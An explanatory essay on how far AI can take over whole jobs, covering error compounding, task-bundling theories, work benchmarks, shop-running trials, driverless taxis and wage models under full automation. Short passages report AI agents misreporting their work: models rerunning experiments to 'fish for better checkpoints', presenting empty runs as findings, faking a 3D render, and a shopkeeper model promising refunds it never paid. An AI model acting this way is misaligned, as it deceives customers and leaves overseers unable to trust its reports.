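None of these dates deserves much trust. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, the respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field.

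A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), doesn't settle the matter. Its panel was questioned in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this by 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, said 2047. The definition required an AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional on only 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could meet that standard without being able to fill a single role, if the other 10% always included something essential.

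### Errors that multiply

The simplest reason a missing tenth might matter is that small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the whole job correctly 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. Longer jobs require much higher reliability. With 1,000 steps, even 99.9% reliability per step gives a success rate of about 37%, and a year in most roles involves far more than 1,000 steps.

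In most work, some mistakes get caught and not every mistake ruins the whole task, but the calculation assumes the opposite. If a second reader catches nine mistakes in ten, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time effectively gets it right 99.5% of the time, and finishes all 20 steps correctly about 90% of the time. This is why organisations use drafts and second readers. A machine that checks its own work may gain less, since it could easily miss the same mistake twice.

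Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested how quickly AI performance falls as tasks get longer. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to the output of 41 language models on text-based tasks from thousands of job descriptions, and judged 60% of it usable without edits. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points. If each hour of work carried the same independent chance of failure, a model that succeeded on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on only 0.6% of ten-hour ones.

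In METR's software tests, success does fall steeply as tasks get longer. The difference may be that one bad line often makes a whole program fail, while a manager can live with a clumsy paragraph in a report. The raters were also judging single tasks, and a mistake in a sales forecast might not show up until someone had ordered the stock.

Failure rates are also falling. Mertens and colleagues find that they halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues. Even 97% would be mediocre for a whole role, since 20 such tasks in a row would all be acceptable only 54% of the time. But this objection mostly doesn't apply to a superintelligence. Errors compound for human workers too, and a system that outperforms the best of them at long projects must make fewer serious mistakes or catch more of them.

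### One weak task

A production process can also protect workers if the qualities of its different tasks multiply, so that one badly done task ruins the rest. The economist Michael Kremer named his theory of such processes after the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

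Suppose a worker splits 40 hours equally among four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Now the firm automates two of the tasks with a machine that is half as good. The worker has 20 hours for each remaining task and does it twice as well, so output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2, which is still 1. If the machine is as good as the worker was, output rises to 4.

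If the firm automates all four tasks with a machine of quality 1, output falls back to 1. Once it has automated three, the worker spends all 40 hours on the fourth, so automating that task raises output only if the machine does it more than four times as well as the worker originally did. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that averaging each task's automation risk will overstate how many workers lose their jobs.

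The model favors people by assuming that quality rises in proportion to time. Spending 40 hours on a task that used to take ten rarely makes the result four times as good. The example also leaves out wages, and a firm that has to pay the worker would replace them sooner. More importantly, the worker is protected only while machines are mediocre at something. A superintelligence would probably meet the fourfold threshold at most cognitive tasks, and keeping the worker would then lower the quality of the whole product.

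The change could also be abrupt. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas points out that if automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains much more when it is the last human task in a job than when 19 others remain, because the firm can stop paying the worker only once no human tasks are left. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things. A reader commenting on the article concluded that consultants will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value.

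### Bundles that are costly to split

A job can also stay intact because dividing it between a person and a machine is expensive. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) call a job a weak bundle if a firm can cheaply separate its tasks, and a strong bundle if it can't. AI takes over some of the tasks in a weak bundle, which narrows the job, while in a strong bundle it helps with the work but the person stays.

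Travel agents had both kinds of work. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest, and online booking took them over. Employment is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remain mostly plan expensive and complicated trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent gives several reasons why a bundle might be strong. Sometimes nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. A senior manager at a customer service firm in Hangzhou, which had used its own AI model for two years, said that passing calls back and forth between AI and staff would cost too much, because a routine call can turn delicate halfway through. Some tasks also make the worker better at others, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to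 the patient.

These are good reasons to expect firms to keep people while AI can do only part of a job, but almost no reason to expect it once AI can do all of it. The Hangzhou firm needs its staff because its AI handles delicate calls badly. If the AI handled them well, nobody would have to pass calls back and forth, and keeping a person involved would be the more costly arrangement. Similarly, an AI that both talks to the patient and reads the scan gets the same benefit from combining those tasks as a radiologist does, so the tasks can stay together with the AI doing all of them.

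AI could also weaken bundles by making coordination easier. According to a summary of Garicano's work from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, if coordination costs fall, AI does more of the tasks and "only shells of jobs remain". A strong bundle also protects only the person who holds it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to supply part of the work. This looks like the case of the accountants and their clerks.

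### Redesigning the work

Instead of fitting a machine into a job designed for a person, firms can change the work to suit the machine. Herbert Simon noticed in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility, and *The Future of Employment* gives several examples. Building sites are irregular and muddy, which is hard on robots, so some builders make parts of the house in a factory, where conditions vary little. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors to guide robots that had trouble finding their way around.

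A role can disappear without a machine ever filling it. Amazon's website sold and recommended books, and the bookshop assistant's other tasks, such as tidying the shelves, stopped mattering to its customers. A list of tasks that machines can't do is therefore weak evidence that a role is safe, because a firm may find a way to do without those tasks.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a less drastic kind of redesign. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the drafting, the data scientist has to check the draft. If AI also finds and analyses the data, the draft is still the only thing to check. Giving the analysis back to a person would mean an extra handover and possibly an extra check. So the firm may leave the analysis to the AI even if a person would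 do it better, provided the AI is reliable enough.

Being better than AI at one step in the middle may therefore not be enough to keep a job. This is also a reason to expect sudden changes, since a small gain in reliability can make a much longer chain worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues find some support in data on how people use AI. When similar steps occur in different kinds of work, AI is more likely to do a step where it also does the steps next to it. For most occupations they had to use a language model to guess the order of the steps, but they got similar results from business processes that practitioners had put in order.

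In their model, a person still checks the end of every chain, which is an assumption about current AI. If the AI is much better than the person checking it, the check may add very little.

Redesign takes time. Serôdio points out in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that factories began installing electric power about forty years before it made them noticeably more productive, because owners had to rebuild the factories around it. The last tasks may be especially slow to automate. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn from data, and find that even when the economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks people do shrinks more and more slowly. A superintelligence might learn from much less data and redesign factories much faster than human engineers did, so these are reasons to expect a delay, but possibly not a long one.

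### Unforeseen cases and liability

No contract covers everything. A building contract may say that the work must finish in March, but not what happens when the electrician and the plumber both need the same wall on the same day. Somebody needs the authority to decide such cases. Economists call this authority a residual decision right. Garicano argues that holding it depends more on standing than on intelligence, because others must be able to sue, sack or blame the person who decides, and the people who lose must accept the decision as fair.

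A superintelligence would presumably be good at deciding which tradesman gets the wall. It could also have the authority to decide, at least in private business, if the contract required both tradesmen to follow its instructions. Many people already take orders from software that assigns deliveries or shifts. Whether people would accept a superintelligence's decisions as fair is harder to predict, and probably depends on how much they stand to lose.

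Serôdio argues more persuasively that some contracts are incomplete because one side is hiding something. A firm can't see how hard its workers are trying, and the workers can't see whether the firm will keep its promises. More intelligence doesn't automatically solve this, because trust is a belief about what someone will do later. Serôdio concludes that firms may go on employing people even if AI surpasses them at everything. But a firm that replaced all its workers would no longer need to monitor their effort. It would need to know whether its AI was pursuing the firm's aims, which is the alignment problem. If owners can't solve that problem, they have a strong reason to keep people in important positions, however capable the AI is.

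Liability combines two obstacles, one of which is the cost of mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues count the risks of unreliability, broken regulations and lost reputation as part of the cost of using AI, so a system that is cheap to run can still be the more expensive choice. Better AI lowers that cost. An insurer should eventually charge less to cover an AI that makes fewer mistakes than a human accountant. The injured party also doesn't need a human accountant to sue, because they can sue the company that used the AI, which has more money than an accountant would.

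The other obstacle is that the law requires a person in some roles. An accountant's signature on an audit, like a finance minister's signature, has a legal force that an AI would not gain through better judgement alone. A firm can't redesign its work to avoid this, because its bank wants an audit that satisfies the regulator, even if another document would be more accurate. Public offices have stronger protection, since a finance ministry can't abolish the post of minister when it reorganises its work.

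Still, legislators can change such laws. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire the necessary standing, though he notes that the registries, licences and courts that support human managers took centuries to build. These laws also protect the position but not much of the work. If a law requires only a human signature, one accountant could sign a thousand AI-prepared audits a year and carry the legal risk for all of them while doing almost no accounting.

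## How AI performs when given a whole job

Tests of AI at work range from writing one document on request to running a shop for months or driving passengers with nobody at the wheel. AI mostly does worse when a test covers more of a role, though driverless taxis are a big exception. But its scores are rising on almost all of these tests.

### Single documents

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid and mostly digital occupations, in fields including finance, healthcare and government. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and each ends in a product such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert ranks a model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

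Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that in the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for its GPT-5.4.

That is far short of doing 83% of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone had already worked out which document the client needed and gathered the files, which is the hard part in many offices. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are, and an accountant who usually does better work than their colleagues but occasionally invents a figure is hard to employ.

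The graders may also have been influenced by formatting. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when it submitted plain text and 48% when it submitted a PowerPoint file. The tasks also differed between the two formats, so formatting may not explain the whole gap.

### Long tasks

METR's time horizons, which now reach 27 hours, are easy to misread because they measure how long tasks take people, not AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The agents are usually several times faster than the professionals.

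GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it succeeded 50% of the time on average. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in which third could get a lot of use out of GPT-5.

Kinniment and colleagues found that, at coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled humans tested. Their judgement is also improving, from a low base. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

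METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do anyone's job. The professionals it timed were new to each task, so they were slower than someone who already knew the project. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and they come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Agents did worse on messier work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Progress in those fields was similarly exponential, but the horizons were very different.

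The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours could therefore have a true horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

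Horizons also look much shorter inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a forecast built on METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its own research work. At 80% reliability, the forecast horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The comparison is somewhat rough, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a different index, not measured by METR, and some of the jobs researchers hand to agents may be impossible.

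Agents at OpenAI do much better on long jobs than a 12-minute horizon suggests. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their unaided success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Since the agents fail surprisingly often at short jobs yet finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour ones, something other than length must be causing many of the failures. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

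### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* covers more of a role, because the AI has to deliver a finished job that somebody paid for. The test consists of 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to the data company Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

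When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, nearly double the next-best model's rate, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July 2026 and puts the figure at 16.1%.

Some of this improvement came from better equipment. The newer models each had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, not much less than the median client paid a human.

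One project was to redraw a client's bathroom and produce realistic pictures of the new design. GPT-5.5 handed in a good-looking picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was a crude, misshapen block. Catching this requires opening the 3D file, which AI graders are bad at. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3%. This is a serious problem for automating whole roles, because a firm that wanted to remove people from the job entirely would also need AI to check the work.

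This problem may also shrink fairly soon. Both the workers and the judge struggled to operate ordinary desktop software, and newer models are better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, and took about half as long per task.

Longer projects were no harder for the AI than short ones, which matches what Mertens and colleagues found for text-based tasks. For example, the models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some artwork that would take a person hours.

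The test still leaves out much of a freelancer's work. The client's brief is complete and never changes, and the AI doesn't have to win the commission, chase payment or keep the client happy enough to come back.

### Running a shop

Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs have tested AI in something closer to a real job. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

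Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius proper tools for tracking stock and customers, and added an AI chief executive. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The chief executive helped little, since it approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have mattered more. Even so, when *The Wall Street Journal* installed a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock and buying a PlayStation.

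Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Part of the model's profit came from promising customers refunds that it didn't pay. In 2026 Andon Labs also opened a real shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. Luna hired staff, but Andon Labs was their legal employer.

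Stronger models have since replaced all those in these trials, so the losses are weak evidence of what AI could do today. The customers were also unusual, because many worked at an AI company or a newspaper and were trying to trick the shopkeeper for fun. But bargaining with people who want to cheat you is a normal part of retail, and tests based on documents and freelance projects don't measure it at all. Unlike a human shopkeeper, Claudius also had none of its own money at stake, because Anthropic paid for any stock it gave away.

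### Open-ended research

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch AI researchers Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that the organization's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they use for employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models.

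Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the standard for employees. The test is slightly unfair to AI, though. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the test once AI can do them, the remaining score will understate how much of the job AI can do.

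A second Epoch test covers a whole research project. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

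Both models then reported more success than they had. They reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check everything such an AI researcher handed in, which removes much of the saving. Newer models that probably knew the published method did better but still could not match it, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. The test has used only one human invention so far, which may have been an unusually good idea.

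People who use the models every day can be much more impressed. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), whose reviewers tried the model on every practical job they could think of, calls it a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. But the reviewers chose those jobs, and choosing the right job is a large part of an engineer's role.

AI can also change a field without filling anyone's role in it. METR estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration.

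### Driverless taxis

In 2003, economists used city driving as an example of work that needed a human. But by February 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in cars with no driver. Waymo calculates that across 127 million miles, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places.

People still do some of the driver's old work. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it can request advice from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Other workers clean, charge and repair the cars. In Atlanta, Waymo has also paid delivery drivers to close doors that passengers left open, a small task that is easy to overlook when listing what a taxi driver does.

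A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how the people still involved in an automated job can become a bottleneck. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request for a person to confirm. So many lights were out at once that the requests piled up and cars stood still in the road. Most human drivers coped with this real version of Turing's broken traffic light.

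Someone also has to be responsible for how a car is driven. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine. The law now holds the company responsible instead of a driver, and it could do the same in many other jobs.

Driverless taxis are good evidence that a machine can replace the person in a role, but weaker evidence about how easily this could happen in other occupations. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and spent many years and billions of dollars on a single occupation, starting in cities it had mapped in detail. A taxi ride also has a clear goal and usually ends within an hour.

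### General-purpose robots

Robots that could do many kinds of physical work are much further behind. Even the best factory trials are narrow. The robot company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts and helped to build over 30,000 cars. The robots did only one task, and the parts always arrived in much the same way.

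Plans announced for 2026 and after are also cautious. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that Atlas robots would start sorting parts at its Georgia factory in 2028 and move on to assembly around 2030. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in late 2025, but it planned to have an employee control the robot remotely, through its cameras, for chores the robot had not learned.

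Software has improved much faster than such timetables assume, and better AI could speed up progress in robotics too. But factories still have to build each robot, and even a robot that drops only one plate in a hundred would be a poor dishwasher. Based on current benchmarks, AI threatens the jobs of electricians and carers less than those of illustrators.

### Call centres

Benchmarks don't show whether employers cut jobs. Call centres are a good place to check, because the work is mostly conversation and looking things up, which language models do well, and many firms already use chatbots for it.

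The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Salesforce, a business software company, made deeper cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

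These are the companies' own accounts, and Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so it has a reason to credit them for the cuts. Two firms are also too few to show what has happened to call centre employment as a whole, and firms cut support staff for other reasons. But headcounts can lag far behind what AI can do. Firms that keep people for difficult calls could cut jobs much faster once chatbots handled those calls well.

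### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between AI's performance on single tasks and on whole jobs is closing, but the estimated speed depends heavily on how it is measured. On the *Remote Labor Index*, the success rate rose sixfold in nine months. The same growth for another nine months would take it to 100%, which is hard to believe because new equipment explains some of the rise and AI probably succeeded at the easiest projects first.

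Failures may be a better guide, because an employer has to pay someone to deal with them. The table shows how long each test's failure rate would take to halve if it kept falling at its pace so far. For GDPval, a failure means the expert preferred the professional's work to the AI's.

| Work | Earlier failure rate | Later failure rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents (GDPval) | 52.4%, September 2025 | 17%, March 2026 | about 4 months |
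| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | 77%, March 2026 | 54%, October 2026 | about 14 months |
| Freelance projects (*Remote Labor Index*) | 97.5%, October 2025 | 84.2%, July 2026 | about 3.5 years |

These figures are rough, since each trend rests on two data points and the standards of success differ. On this measure, AI is improving fastest at the work that covers the smallest part of a role. At the pace in the bottom row, agents would still fail one freelance project in twenty around 2040. That projection probably far understates the pace of progress, because scores on a new test often rise slowly from zero and then quickly. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of sudden jumps in the text-based tasks they studied, but steady progress at the rate they measured would still bring large gains within a decade.

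AI companies expect much faster progress than that. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it has already met its target of an automated research intern by September 2026. If OpenAI succeeds, the Epoch tests should show early signs of it, because staff would start accepting work they now send back.

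## Whether people would still earn wages once machines could do all work

In most economic models of full automation, people still work. Even when machines can do everything better, a person can often keep a job by accepting lower pay, which can make them cheaper to hire than a machine. The models differ on whether that pay would be enough to live on.

### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for expecting people to keep working is comparative advantage, which means being the producer who gives up least by doing a job. The economist David Ricardo used the idea to explain why countries trade. The economics blogger Noah Smith defends applying it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), using the example of a doctor and an electrical engineer. The table gives a version with illustrative numbers.

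| Producer | Medical appointments per hour | or circuit designs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 20 |
| Person | 2 | 1 |

Suppose one AI and five people can each see patients or design circuits. The AI is better at both jobs, but it could finish two designs in the time it takes to see one patient, while a person could finish only half a design in the time they take to see one. If the AI sees patients and the people design circuits, they produce ten appointments and five designs an hour. If they swap, they still produce ten appointments, but 20 designs. The AI's owner therefore does better by leaving the patients to people.

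The example also shows how much those people can earn. In an hour, a person does two appointments, which would take the AI a fifth of an hour. So nobody will pay a person more per hour than a fifth of what an hour of AI costs. If AI is scarce and rents for $1,000 an hour, a person can earn up to $200 an hour. If it rents for $5, a person can earn at most $1. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases, so it can determine who should do which job but not whether the wage is enough to live on.

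In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses that well-paid work for everyone is possible but not guaranteed, and that it requires some limit on AI that does not apply to people. The most plausible limit is computing power, or compute, because people don't need chips to work.

### Cheap copies and scarce land

Compute limits the number of AI workers less if chips are plentiful, since an AI worker's owner can run another copy on any spare chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, or billions if they use efficient open models. These agents could not do all human work, but a better model might spread quickly across the same chips.

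Smith replies that no amount of AI makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society finds more uses for AI, and the extra demand pushes its price back up. This could happen, but demand won't necessarily grow faster than the supply of chips. Smith makes a better argument that the rising cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years, could keep compute scarce.

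Land and energy are a bigger problem, because people and machines both need them. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land under city stables and the time spent caring for horses became more valuable for other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for fun, but far fewer of them. Smith accepts that owners of AI could similarly bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He wants laws to limit how much land and energy data centres use, so the optimistic case depends partly on politics.

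### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what would happen to wages in the long run if AI could do everything and compute kept growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from the idea that people, computers or both together can do each kind of work:

work done = human work + compute ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human work. AI can do everything once α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be very large for some. Restrepo assumes that enough compute could make up for a machine therapist's lack of a human touch. Some patients would dispute that assumption.

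The model then divides work into bottleneck and accessory work. Output cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, doing science, policing and making decisions. Growth does not require accessory work, which Restrepo now calls "supplementary", even if people value it. His examples include hospitality, literature, judging court cases and possibly academic economics.

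If people did all the policing and computers did everything else, growing compute would produce more and more of everything except policing, which would start to hold back growth. Extra policing would eventually become valuable enough to justify using compute for it, however much compute it took. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck, so machines would eventually do at least some of the work in each one. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because in Ricardo's theory a very large country can produce both goods while its small partner specialises, and machines are like the large country and people like the small one.

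Accessory work can stay entirely human, because its value need not rise as the economy grows.

Once machines do some of every bottleneck, an hour of human work has the same effect as a bit of extra compute. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before full automation, people and computers could multiply each other's output, so more computers made each worker more valuable. After full automation, their outputs only add together, so more computers no longer raise what a worker contributes. If ten units of compute can replace a worker, that worker adds only what ten units would produce, whether the economy has a million units or a trillion.

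The cost of compute also caps wages, because a firm will not pay $30 for an hour of work that $20 of compute could do. In bottleneck work, the wage settles at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. In accessory work that only people do, the wage is below that cost, because a higher wage would have made the work worth automating.

As Q grows and H stays roughly the same, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero, though this could take a long time. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform 10^21 operations a second, only as many as a thousand to a million human brains. That figure is now out of date, but if full automation arrived while compute was still scarce, there would be plenty left for people to do. Restrepo also cites 10^54 operations a second as possible in the very long run, which would make the computing power of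 all human brains combined negligible by comparison.

Wages can rise even as their share of income shrinks. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology multiplies everything in the formula. As technology improves, wages rise, but more slowly than total output.

### A rough estimate of the cap

The cost of renting as much compute as a brain uses gives a very rough estimate of the cap. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 at the precision AI normally needs. In mid-October 2026 it rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

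| Brain's operations per second | H100s to match it | Cap on the hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 |

This is only an illustration, and nobody yet has software that could turn those chips into a complete worker. The caps range from far less than an American cleaner earns to more than most lawyers charge. Using the median advertised price of $3.53 would raise them all by 29%, a small change given that the brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

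The brain's total computation may also overstate what a machine would need to do a job. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* notes that a computer can do a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. A machine accountant would not have to reproduce everything an accountant's brain does, so its work could cost much less than the table suggests. A machine plumber, however, would also need a body, which would add to the cost of renting chips.

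The cap would also change over time. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, even the $2,740 cap would drop to about $1.25 within three years. But full automation would make chips far more useful, so their owners could charge more for them.

### The point at which wages collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the economists who wrote *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look at the path to full automation. In their model, people earn more than machines only while workers are scarce in the tasks that machines can't do. That scarcity ends when the automated share of tasks reaches:

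(K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)

K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour, measured in units that do the same amount of work. If K equals L, the threshold is half of all tasks. If K is ten times L, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

In the ten-to-one example, wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. They fall before full automation because workers crowd into the few tasks left to them, until some have to compete with machines directly. Wages stop falling when a worker earns the same as an equivalent unit of machinery.

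Investment in machinery raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If machines take over the last task after 20 years, wages in the simulations rise slightly and then collapse before then. If that happens after five years, wages collapse after about three. If people keep doing a long tail of tasks, wages start to recover around the ninth year. After full automation, no amount of saving and investment can restore wages, but better technology still can.

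A newer model suggests that some workers could do very well before the threshold. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the economy only to 2030 and assume that AI does only cognitive work. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. Electricians in that scenario could reasonably conclude that AI had raised their pay, but the gain might not last once robots could do wiring.

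### Wages too low to live on

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that pay could fall so low that people could not live on it. His argument uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

L is the number of workers, including AI ones, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. Nobody can make much more land, so if workers and capital both become n times as plentiful, output grows less than n times and wages fall to n^(−c) times their earlier level.

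How much this matters depends on c. If c is 0.1, the value Korinek and Suh use for scarce resources in one simulation, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital halves wages. Cutting them by 90% would take a ten-billionfold increase, and better technology could offset much of that loss. Barnett expects innovation to support wages for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would, over 30,000 years, multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

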